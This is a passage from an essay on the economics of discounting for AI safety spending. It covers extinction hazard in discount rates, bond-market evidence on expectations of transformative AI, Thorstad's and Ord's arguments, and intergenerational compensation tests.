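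Uncertain growth affects the value of future money far more than the value of survival, because the growth term cancels out of the latter. Uncertainty about ρ can have a similar effect on the value of survival, though. Someone who gives equal credence to a ρ of 0.1% and a ρ of 1.5%, and is willing to average across ethical views, should count a unit of wellbeing in 500 years at about 0.3, the average of 0.61 and almost zero. That is half the weight they would give it if they were certain of the lower value.

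### The dismal theorem

In 2009 Weitzman examined an extreme case of the argument about uncertainty, with climate change in mind. He showed in his "dismal theorem" that, under certain conditions, one guaranteed unit of future consumption has infinite value today. Almost any sacrifice made to transfer consumption to the future would then pass a cost-benefit test.

The theorem concerns the possibility that consumption collapses. With u′(c) = c^(−η), the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the logarithm of consumption followed a bell curve whose spread analysts knew, the worst outcomes would be improbable enough to keep the average value of an extra dollar finite. But analysts have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for their uncertainty about it gives the distribution fat tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks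 slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of an extra dollar then rises faster than the probability falls, so the average is infinite. More data of the same kind makes the tails thinner, but the average remains infinite.

Weitzman suggested capping the worst loss at a figure resembling the value of a statistical life (VSL), but for civilisation as a whole, rather than concluding that society should spend everything it has. He conceded that the recommended spending would then depend heavily on the cap, which nobody knows how to set.

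Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tails are fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption nears zero. If either condition fails, the calculation gives a finite answer. He also thought the second condition conflicts with how people behave. It implies that people would pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, yet societies spend modest amounts on watching for asteroids and accept many other tiny risks of disaster.

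Nordhaus's objection to the formula is persuasive. In the version of Jones's formula used above, life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below one-sixteenth of today's American level, or $2,500 a year. Many people live on less than that and want to go on living, so the formula can't be trusted when consumption is near zero, which is where the infinity arises. But a finite answer can be very large, so Nordhaus's reply doesn't show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives catastrophes enough weight.

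The theorem applies more naturally to catastrophes that leave impoverished survivors than to extinction, because an extra unit of consumption would be extremely valuable to those survivors. Extinction itself does not produce the infinity. Each person can lose at most the wellbeing of the rest of her life, which is finite, and a dollar saved for a world without people does no good.

### What interest rates reveal about AI

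If investors expect AI to bring explosive growth or extinction, real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be higher today. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. With ρ at 1% and η at 1, Chow and colleagues calculate that growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries had at the time, whereas growth of 30% gives 31%. A yearly chance of extinction adds to ρ, so a 2% chance would raise the real rate by about two percentage points.

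Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a 2023 post, *AGI and the EMH*. They observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Low rates are better evidence against explosive growth than against a modest risk of extinction. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years, as in the running example, is about 0.1% a year and would raise interest rates by only a tenth of a percentage point. A bond trader would struggle to notice that increase, even though the $1,000 purchase that reduces the risk easily passes a cost-benefit test.

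The argument depends on growth and interest rates moving together, and earlier studies had found only a weak link. Chow and colleagues thought those studies measured real rates badly because they had to guess what inflation lenders expected. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, including American data from 1999 onward and British data from 1985 onward, and long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher when forecasters expected faster growth, and higher rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using unexpected changes in the value of patents, they also found that expectations of faster growth cause rates to rise. None of these countries experienced growth anywhere near 30%, so extending the relationship that far relies on theory.

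The theory that expected growth raises interest rates has exceptions. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing. The economist Philip Trammell has shown why this could matter. If growth brings new products that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable however much they already consume. A cure for ageing, for example, would give even very rich people something worth saving for. Rates might also stay flat if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', since growth that lifts everyone equally would not make an extra dollar less useful. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions but point out that expected extinction would still raise rates.

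Another objection is that traders have little incentive to correct the market. Someone who bets on higher interest rates because she expects extinction can't enjoy her winnings, and if AI makes everyone rich she hardly needs them. She can spend more now, but one person's spending won't move the bond market. A reader's comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, adds that fund managers earn nothing by working out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10% and advising clients to spend their savings. This weakens the case for treating interest rates as a forecast of extinction. The objection is weaker for forecasts of growth, because a trader who expects other investors to change their minds soon can profit while money still matters.

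Later models disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that whoever is wealthy when AI replaces human labour will control most of the AI systems. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16% in the main scenarios, compared with about 3% without this competition. In a second paper, quoted by the financial news outlet Blockworks, Maresca finds that the rate on safe loans can fall to nearly zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In that model, AI enriches shareholders, while holders of safe bonds face lower or less certain earnings and want to save more.

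The best-known market evidence comes from the response to new AI models. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US government bond yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around model releases in 2023 and 2024. It also showed that extinction ("doom") and limitless abundance ("bliss") affect bond prices in the same way, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. An economist who takes the discount rate from the bond market therefore can't tell how much of it reflects expected riches and how much reflects the danger that safety spending is meant to reduce.

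The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Yields changed little around the other 13. The overall result is statistically significant in a window of 15 trading days either side of a release, but not in a 30-day window after correcting for testing many maturities.

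If the Ramsey logic is right, good news about AI should raise yields. In a simple version of that model with η at 2, the change in yields around the average release implies a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss. Over 30 releases, the total is about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They also find that the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to inflation-linked ones, which a change in the chance of doom or bliss can't explain by itself.

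They discuss three other explanations. Maresca's is that the people who buy safe bonds don't share in AI's gains. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, which save a larger share of their income, and the extra saving pushes rates down. The third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. There is some evidence against the third, because the cost of insuring against an American default showed no clear change. The data can't distinguish between the other two, and under either one, yields could fall while investors expect faster growth.

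Interest rates have nevertheless risen since 2020. Many estimates of the US natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point. Several economists have attributed this to expectations of AI-driven productivity. But in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) find that their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points during the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government borrowing accounts for about a fifth of the rise, and most of the rise remains unexplained. These findings are only partly independent confirmation of Andrews and Farboodi, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed their research in choosing release dates. The method also can't detect gradual changes in beliefs about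 AI between releases.

Company spending suggests higher growth expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the paper's model as implying high but very uncertain economic growth. Bond prices don't reflect comparable optimism. Even if AI explained the whole one-point rise in the natural rate, and η were 1, the rise would correspond to one extra point of yearly growth, a 1% yearly extinction risk, or some mixture of the two.

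## How the chance of extinction enters the discount rate

In the model that Chow and colleagues used, a yearly chance of extinction raises interest rates just as impatience does. It has a similar effect in a cost-benefit analysis, where even someone who rejects pure time preference (ρ = 0) has a reason to give less weight to distant generations, because those generations may never exist.

The extinction hazard, h, is the yearly probability that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). At 0.1% a year, that is 90% after a century and 37% after a thousand years. An analyst multiplies each future year's wellbeing by this chance and by the discount factor for pure time preference, e^(−ρt). If each year that humanity survives is worth v, adding up all future years gives

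V = ∫₀^∞ v · e^(−(ρ + h)t) dt = v / (ρ + h)

If ρ is zero, the whole future is worth 1,000 times the present year when h is 0.1%, and 100 times when h is 1%. If ρ is 2% and h is 0.1%, it is worth about 48 times as much. The discount rate for money becomes r = ρ + h + ηg, and HM Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk is partly an allowance for h.

### When the policy changes the hazard

For most projects, an analyst can take h, the chance of extinction, as given. A new bridge doesn't affect h, so the bridge's value is the same whether a 1% discount rate reflects impatience or the risk of extinction. But AI safety spending is meant to lower h, so an analyst valuing it can't treat h as fixed.

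Suppose two people both discount future wellbeing at 1% a year. The first has a ρ of 0.9% and an h of 0.1%, while the second has a ρ of zero and an h of 1%. Both value the future at 100 years' worth of current wellbeing. Halving the hazard raises that to 105 years for the first person and 200 for the second. An analyst who applied the same 1% rate before and after the policy would miss the gain in both cases.

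The size of the gain also depends on how long the reduction lasts. A one-off cut of Δ in the chance of extinction saves the whole future with probability Δ, so it is worth Δ · v/(ρ + h). A permanent cut in the yearly hazard, from h to h − Δ, is worth

v/(ρ + h − Δ) − v/(ρ + h) = Δ · v / [(ρ + h)(ρ + h − Δ)]

For small cuts, this is close to dividing by ρ + h twice, so time preference reduces the value of a permanent cut much more. The table shows the value of both kinds of cut in years of the world's current wellbeing.

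| ρ | h | Whole future | One-off cut of 0.1 points today | Permanent cut of a tenth in h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 111 |
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 1% | 33 | 0.03 | 1.1 |

When h is 0.1%, raising ρ from zero to 2% divides the value of the one-off cut by 21 and the value of the permanent cut by nearly 500.

The $1,000 buys a one-off cut in extinction risk, and waiting ten years for that cut reduces its value by at most about a quarter. Even in the bottom row, the cut is worth about nine days of the world's wellbeing and costs about four days of American GDP per person.

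AI safety work can produce a one-off or a longer-lasting cut in the chance of extinction. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes "step hazard", the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties are still unknown, from "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world. Tests that make one such advance safer give a one-off cut, while research can have longer-lasting effects. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety knowledge as cumulative, and enough of it to halve today's hazard also halves every later hazard.

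But such knowledge may lose its value as AI systems change. If the protection fades by 10% a year, cutting a 0.1% hazard by a tenth is worth about one year of the world's wellbeing when ρ is zero, compared with 111 years if the protection lasts forever. Research is therefore worth far more if it still works on later systems.

Whether the hazard will last is just as important. In Gan's main scenario, which comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the probability of catastrophe is 75% over an 18-month "takeoff". The takeoff is the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, or 0.92 a year. If an analyst treated that hazard as permanent, the whole future would be worth about 13 months. If the hazard falls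 to 0.1% a year after the takeoff, the future is worth about 250 years, even with the same 75% chance of catastrophe.

### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that people who think existential risk is high should value reducing it less than they usually do. (Existential risk covers extinction and equally permanent losses of humanity's potential.) He starts with a model from another philosopher, Toby Ord, in which there is no time preference. Each century that humanity survives is worth c and carries the same probability q of extinction. (Thorstad writes v and r.) The future is worth

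V = c(1 − q) + c(1 − q)² + … = c(1 − q)/q

This is four centuries' worth if q is 20%, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving the century by fq. Survival secures this century, worth c, and the future after it, worth c(1 − q)/q, which add up to c/q. The policy is therefore worth

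fq × c/q = fc

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is higher, the policy removes more of it but saves a proportionally shorter future. Halving the risk is worth half a century whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and eliminating it entirely is worth no more than one century.

If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, a higher background risk makes it less valuable. The 0.1-point cut is worth ten years of the world's wellbeing when risk is 1% a century, but only six months when it is 20%. Six months of the world's wellbeing is still worth far more than the $1,000 purchase costs, so Thorstad's result doesn't count against the purchase. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is *astronomically* valuable and therefore matters far more than problems such as global poverty.

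Thorstad also considers more generous assumptions. If a policy removes a fraction f of the risk in every future century, it is worth (f/(1 − f)) · c/q, where c is the value of a century and q is the risk per century. At 20% risk, permanently removing a tenth of the risk is worth five-ninths of a century, and removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. If the value of each century also grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, removing a tenth of only this century's risk is worth 4.5 centuries at 20% risk and almost 50,000 at 0.2%. Reducing risk is therefore most likely to have astronomical value when the risk is low, which is awkward for people who cite a high risk as their reason for concern.

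This awkwardness largely disappears for someone with a positive ρ. Permanently removing a small fraction f of the yearly hazard is worth about fhv/(ρ + h)², which rises with h until h equals ρ. In the table above, removing a tenth of the hazard is worth less at a hazard of 1% than at 0.1% if ρ is zero, but five times as much if ρ is 2%. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, so anyone who discounts wellbeing at 1% or 2% should value a proportional cut more at that risk than at a lower one. They still can't give the cut an astronomical value, because a ρ of 2% caps the value of the whole future at 50 years' worth. Thorstad suggests that the risk of extinction could also reduce the weight of the far future for people who think it gets too much but reject pure time preference.

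### The time of perils

People who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable often reply that the risk won't stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as passing through a "time of perils", in which it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Suppose risk is q for N centuries, including this one, and much lower afterwards. If V_safe is the value of the future that begins once the danger has passed, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

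fc[1 − (1 − q)^N] + fq(1 − q)^(N−1) · V_safe

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can't exceed fc. The second is the increased chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of current value, for a policy that cuts this century's 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
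| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The reply therefore works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown either. He argues that if new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future even more dangerous. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce risk to such a low level. China and India each have over 15% of the world's population, so even perfect global unity would multiply the number of people whose safety their governments consider by less than seven. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000,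 compared with 1 in 6 for all causes. A few colonists on Mars would be poor protection against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to AI safety, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks. An earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), limits his doubts to arguments that don't appeal to AI. In the replies to Riley Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, one reader objected that AI is the main reason most people expect risk to fall. Another thought it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce all risks almost to zero for ever, and a third warned that the danger of AI escaping human control might return each century. A reader named Wei Dai answered the charge of wishful thinking by asking what could plausibly cause a 10% risk every century for the rest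 of time. He thought a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions.

If the danger consists mainly of one transition to advanced AI this century, N is 1. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 20 centuries if the later risk is 0.1% a century. Someone who gives this scenario a 10% probability, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20% a century forever, should value the policy at about two centuries, which is 20 times its value if the risk were certain to stay high. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the average depends mostly on the possibility in which the future counts for most. Thorstad's objections are a good reason to give that possibility a low probability, but the value is modest only if the probability is very low.

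### Whether growing wealth brings the hazard down

Thorstad thinks one of the best arguments for a time of perils is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner develop this argument in a model where policy sets the hazard. Technology, A, grows at a steady rate g and determines how much society could consume. A planner chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending money on it or by banning risky kinds of production. Consumption and the hazard are

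C = Ax and h = κ · A^α · x^β

Here κ is a constant. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same. The exponent β measures how strongly the hazard responds to giving up consumption. The planner maximises expected wellbeing, discounted at ρ.

The planner compares the benefit of consuming slightly more with the cost of the added danger. Raising consumption by 1% adds wellbeing in proportion to C^(1−η) (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write γ for η). It also raises the hazard by β%, which puts at risk the whole value of civilisation's future, V. At the best balance,

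C^(1−η) = β · h · V

Early on, people are poor enough that the left side is larger even with x at 1, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less and the future becomes more valuable, so the planner starts to give up consumption. If η is above 1, C^(1−η) keeps falling while V approaches a ceiling, so h has to fall. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

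Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with ρ and g at 2%, η at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. They choose κ so that the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. The hazard then peaks at nearly 0.2% in about 25 years and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe. In the long run, consumption grows by only 0.8% a year because the rest of the growth goes to safety.

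The result depends on three main assumptions. The first is that η is above 1. If η is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual extinction, and if η is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. The second is that β exceeds α, so that society can reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Thorstad gives a reason to doubt this in some cases. He reports that leading writers on existential risk oppose developing technology to deflect asteroids, because people might also use it to direct asteroids towards the Earth.

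The third assumption is that a single planner chooses the best policy. Safety benefits every country, so each has an incentive to leave the cost to others. In a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of falling behind rivals can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people become. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures could weaken or reverse their results. For AI, the single planner is the hardest assumption to defend, because competing companies and governments make the decisions. Thorstad complained that the first draft treated consumption, not technology, as the source of danger. The 2024 version largely fixes this by making the hazard depend directly on technology.

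In this model, the discount rate ρ includes pure time preference and unavoidable natural risks, but leaves out the man-made hazard because the planner controls it. When η is above 1, humanity has some chance of lasting survival at any positive ρ, so even an impatient planner eventually makes the world safe. A lower ρ makes the future more valuable, so the planner accepts less danger along the way. With the simulation's values, halving ρ eventually lowers the hazard by about 43% at any given level of technology.

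The simulated hazard changes over decades and centuries, whereas Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that comes from developing technology quickly, and the hazard still rises and then falls if giving up consumption reduces that risk strongly enough. But growing wealth will do little to reduce the overall risk if most of the danger comes before people have time to grow richer.

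### Comparisons that need no discount rate

Some choices don't require agreement on ρ, on later hazards or on the size of future populations. Ord noticed that ρ cancels out of the main model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, and in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024) he worked out when this happens. He writes the value of the future as

V = ∫₀^∞ S(t) · d(t) · n(t) · u(t) dt

Here S(t) is the chance that humanity survives to year t, d(t) is the weight given to wellbeing in that year, n(t) is the population and u(t) is average wellbeing. Suppose a new technology would multiply wellbeing by k in every future year, but humanity has only a probability s of surviving its introduction. The future is worth V without the technology and skV with it, so taking the risk is worthwhile if

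s > 1/k

V cancels, along with everything inside the integral, so the maximum acceptable risk of extinction is the same whether someone discounts at 5% or not at all, and whether they add up everyone's wellbeing or use the average. That maximum is 50% if the technology would permanently double wellbeing, and 90% if it would multiply wellbeing by ten. Ord finds the 90% figure disconcerting, but points out that slower and more careful development might bring the same benefits at much less risk.

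Ord's result applies to an AI safety choice that changes wellbeing by the same proportion in every later year and leaves population and later hazards unchanged. The choice between building advanced AI at some immediate risk and never building it can meet these conditions, as can a permanent restriction on how people use AI. If such a restriction lowers a one-off risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9%, it is worthwhile at any discount rate as long as it reduces wellbeing by less than about 0.1% in every later year. The risk and the loss of wellbeing don't have to begin today, but they must begin at the same time.

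The net value of the $1,000 purchase depends on ρ and h, because people pay for it once and its benefits last, though it passes at every combination in the first table. Ord notes that the value of a delay depends on how much the near future counts, because a delay trades lost years for a lower risk of extinction. The value of safety research that lowers later hazards also depends on the discount rate, because the research changes S(t). Analysts can still rank two research programmes without a discount rate if they cost the same and one lowers the hazard by at least as much as the other in every year.

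## Whether those who gain could compensate those who lose, across generations

Many choices about AI safety depend on a discount rate, and many economists and lawyers would take that rate from investment returns. They argue that anyone who wants to help people in 2126 can invest money for them, so a policy is a poor way to help if investing the same money would do more for those people. They don't claim that later people matter less. On this view, discounting is a form of the Kaldor-Hicks test in which the people who pay and the people who gain live a century apart.

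### Pareto, Kaldor and Hicks

A change is a Pareto improvement (named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Almost no public policy meets this standard. A new road, for example, fails if even one taxpayer helps pay for it and gets nothing from it.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed weaker tests. Kaldor imagined that the losers could block a change unless the gainers bought their consent, so a change passes his test if the most the gainers would pay for it exceeds the least the losers would accept to put up with it. Hicks imagined that the gainers could go ahead unless the losers paid them to stop, so a change passes his test if the most the losers would pay to prevent it is less than the least the gainers would accept to give it up.

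Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass Kaldor's test and that undoing it can then pass too. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer a mixture of bread and cheese to a slightly larger amount of only one.

| | Ann has | Bob has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20 loaves | 10 cheeses |
| After | 10 loaves | 20 cheeses |

The change makes Bob better off and Ann worse off. Bob could give Ann nine cheeses, which would leave her with 10 loaves and nine cheeses. She prefers that to her original 20 loaves, and Bob still has 11 cheeses instead of 10, so the change passes Kaldor's test. But reversing the change also passes. Ann, who now gains, could give Bob nine of her 20 loaves. He prefers nine loaves and 10 cheeses to 20 cheeses, and she keeps 11 loaves instead of 10.

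The original change fails Hicks's test, because Ann could have paid Bob to leave things as they were. Scitovsky therefore required a change to pass both tests, which prevents the contradiction but leaves cases like this one undecided. Even the double test can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

Reversals arise when a policy changes what people own so much that it changes how much they value it. A decision about whether to build AI systems that replace most human labour could do this, but a new bridge or a modest budget for safety research won't.

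A more familiar objection is that losers who receive nothing have little reason to care that someone could have paid them. Defenders of the test reply that, within one country, most people gain from some policies and lose from others, and governments can use taxes to even out the remaining differences. This reply is weaker over a century, because someone who pays for a policy in 2026 will not be alive to gain from the policies of 2126.

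### Why discounting is a compensation test

Suppose a policy costs $1,000 now and gives people $50,000 in 100 years. If present people invested the $1,000 instead, it would grow by then to about $19,200 at 3% or about $868,000 at 7%. The policy therefore yields more than the investment at 3% but less at 7%.

An analyst who discounts the $50,000 benefit reaches the same verdicts. Its present value is about $2,600 at 3%, which is more than the cost, and about $58 at 7%, which is less. The verdicts match because dividing the benefit by 1.07^100 has the same effect on the comparison as multiplying the cost by 1.07^100. The policy breaks even at a rate of just under 4%.

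At 7%, both groups can do better without the policy. If present people invest $500 and keep the other $500, people in 100 years get about $434,000, more than eight times what the policy would have given them. At 3%, both can do better with the policy. If present people pay $1,000 for it and leave $1,800 less in other investments, they come out $800 ahead. People in 100 years lose about $34,600 from the smaller investments but gain $50,000 from the policy.

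Samida and Weisbach (2007) argue in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting* that, under plausible conditions, every generation can do at least as well if governments discount at the return on capital as it would under any other rule. They give future lives the same weight as present ones and take no position on pure time preference, ρ. Their argument does not always favour people alive today. At 5% interest, compensation for a $1,000 harm suffered 250 years ago comes to almost $200 million, rather than $1,000 without interest.

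Kaplow (2007), in *Discounting Dollars, Discounting Lives*, breaks the calculation into three steps, using the example of urban transit tunnels that take a generation to build:

1. Convert the wellbeing that later passengers get from the tunnels into dollars of their own time.
2. Convert those dollars into present dollars at the market return on capital.
3. Convert the present dollars into wellbeing for people today.

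Only dollars pass from one generation to another, and each conversion between dollars and wellbeing happens within a single generation, so it raises no question about the future. Kaplow concludes that the right discount rate for dollars does not depend on how much a future life counts. He also imagines later people choosing the present generation's policies. He expects them to choose entirely for efficiency, preferring the projects with the highest return for a given sacrifice by their ancestors.

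### Whether anyone would set up the fund

The comparison with a fund is relevant only if the fund is a real alternative. If a government rejects the policy at a 7% discount rate and people spend the $1,000 on themselves, people in 100 years get neither the $50,000 nor the $868,000. How much of the $1,000 people would otherwise have invested is a separate question. For this sort of reason, the economist Robert Lind thought that discounting could not settle whether to transfer resources to later generations, and that the decision was ultimately ethical.

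A fund also pays out only if nobody raids it first. Suppose four generations of trustees each manage the 7% fund for 25 years. Its expected payout is still higher than the policy's if each generation has at least a 49% chance of leaving it intact. But at 49%, the fund has less than a 6% chance of surviving all four generations, and people in 2126 might well prefer a reliable $50,000.

Defenders of the fund can reply that later people can undo policies too, for example by cutting down a forest or burning oil that their grandparents had preserved. This is a fair reply about forests and oil, but if safety spending gets humanity through a dangerous decade, later trustees can't undo that survival.

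The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that climate policy should be compared to saving. People who save for retirement help themselves, but people in rich countries who cut emissions mostly help the descendants of people in poor countries, so he thought of climate policy as a kind of foreign aid. A donor with that motive should ask why she prefers to help Bangladeshis in 2126 rather than poorer Bangladeshis today. Schelling's argument is weaker against AI safety spending because the people who pay for it are among those at risk.

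Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, distinguishes between two kinds of delayed harm. Someone who breathes in a carcinogen at 30 and falls ill at 50 loses later years of her own life, and she may reasonably care less about those years. Someone born in 2100 loses years that are no more distant to him than anyone's are to them. With Matthew Shahabian, Revesz later examined four justifications for discounting benefits to future generations and rejected all of them. At 3%, Revesz and Shahabian observe, $10 million in 500 years is worth almost nothing today. (They give 38 cents, but the formula gives $3.81.)

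### Choosing projects and choosing how much to leave

Defenders of market rates usually reply that these objections conflate two decisions: which projects to choose, and how much to leave to later people overall. *A Primer on Discounting, Climate Change, and Intergenerational Equity* (Bakija 2015) uses a market rate for the first, to identify the efficient choice, and a social rate for the second, to express the ethical value of a future dollar.

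Weisbach and Sunstein (2008), in *Climate Change and Discounting the Future*, apply the distinction to the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus. Even if ethics supports a rate of 1.4%, they would evaluate climate projects at the 5.5% that markets pay. In the example above, $1,000 invested at 5.5% becomes about $211,000 in a century. Someone who cares about people in 2126 should want them to have $211,000 instead of the policy's $50,000. Her low ethical rate is a reason to invest more for them, but it doesn't justify choosing investments with poor returns.

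The logic is sound, but it assumes that someone both rejects the policy and makes the investment. A government that rejects the policy and invests nothing gives up a policy that was far better than nothing, with a present value of about $12,500 at an ethical rate of 1.4%. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, likewise separate the discounting of money from duties to future generations, so someone still has to carry out those duties. At the same Chicago symposium, the law professor Eric Posner went further and argued that regulatory agencies should leave distant generations out of their analyses altogether. Legislators, whose voters are all alive now, would then have to decide what those generations are owed.

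Kysar objects in *Discounting . . . on Stilts* that cost-benefit analysis is supposed to answer questions that its set-up has already settled. The discount factor fixes how much later people's losses count before the analyst has looked at any particular policy. Kaplow, and Samida and Weisbach, can answer that a market rate only measures what money could earn elsewhere. That answer is convincing if the money will actually be invested for later people, but otherwise Kysar's objection is.

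### No heirs to pay

A fund cannot compensate anybody for extinction. Suppose people skip the $1,000 purchase and invest the money for later generations at 7%. People in a century would receive about $868,000 if humanity survives, but they would have lost nothing that needs compensating. If humanity goes extinct, there will be nobody to pay.

People now alive are different, because they can receive compensation in advance. A worker who takes a dangerous job gets extra wages before any accident happens, and a society could likewise receive higher incomes in return for bearing a risk from AI. The Kaldor-Hicks test therefore still works for people now alive. In the running example, they gain on average even without a transfer.

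Even without extinction, the idea of compensation is hard to apply to later generations. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that a person's existence depends on exactly when their parents conceive, so almost any large policy changes who will exist. He asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways or motor cars. A strict policy on AI would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and after a century or so the population might contain nobody who would have existed without it.

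The non-identity problem undermines person-by-person comparisons of policies. If a reckless policy leaves the people of 2126 poor but with lives still worth living, none of them is worse off than they would have been, because they would not have existed under a careful policy. They therefore have no loss to compensate. For the same reason, a careful policy leaves none of the people of 2126 better off. Applied strictly, the Pareto standard counts effects on people now alive and on some of those born soon, and almost nothing after that.

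Samida and Weisbach avoid this result by treating whole generations as the gainers and losers. They give other reasons for this, mainly that debates about discounting concern justice between generations and that each generation can redistribute among its own members. Their approach gets round the non-identity problem, since there will be a generation of 2126 under either policy, whoever belongs to it. But many people can be worse off even if no generation has lost. The approach therefore gives up some of the appeal of the Pareto standard, which lets each person check the claim that nobody has lost against her own life.

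Counting generations doesn't help with extinction, because in one of the two outcomes nobody is alive in 2126. Kaplow sets aside questions of population size in a footnote, so his separation of fairness from efficiency can't guide the part of AI safety that concerns whether later people exist.

Kaldor's test can contradict itself here. Suppose people now alive would accept some risk of extinction in return for faster progress in AI, and that existing benefits the people who exist. Slowing AI down then passes the test, because later people could compensate the living for the delay. But once progress is slow, speeding it up also passes, because the living gain and people who are never born cannot claim compensation. This has the form of Scitovsky's reversal, but it arises because one party is absent, not because the worth of goods changes. The compensation test does not help an analyst choose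 between two ways of avoiding the contradiction. She can decide that nobody gains from coming into existence, so that only the living count, or she can add the value of future lives as a separate sum, as Jones does.

James, in *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe*, proposes deciding whether to act on extinction risks without cost-benefit analysis. He argues that governments will spend too little on survival if they discount at market rates, and will run everything for the benefit of people centuries away if they use very low rates. He would treat handing on a thriving civilisation as a duty, and notes that people don't consult a discount rate when deciding whether to murder someone. He would use market rates only to find the cheapest way of fulfilling that duty.

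James's proposal works well when the duty has a definite target, such as keeping a pollutant below a safe level. But the risk from AI comes in degrees, and each further reduction costs more. A duty to preserve civilisation doesn't settle whether a government should stop at a 1% risk or pay to reach 0.9%, so the government still needs some way to trade risk against cost. James says that the public discussion should include the cost of each possible outcome, but people would then have to make the comparison he wanted to avoid.

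### Who is entitled to be free of the risk
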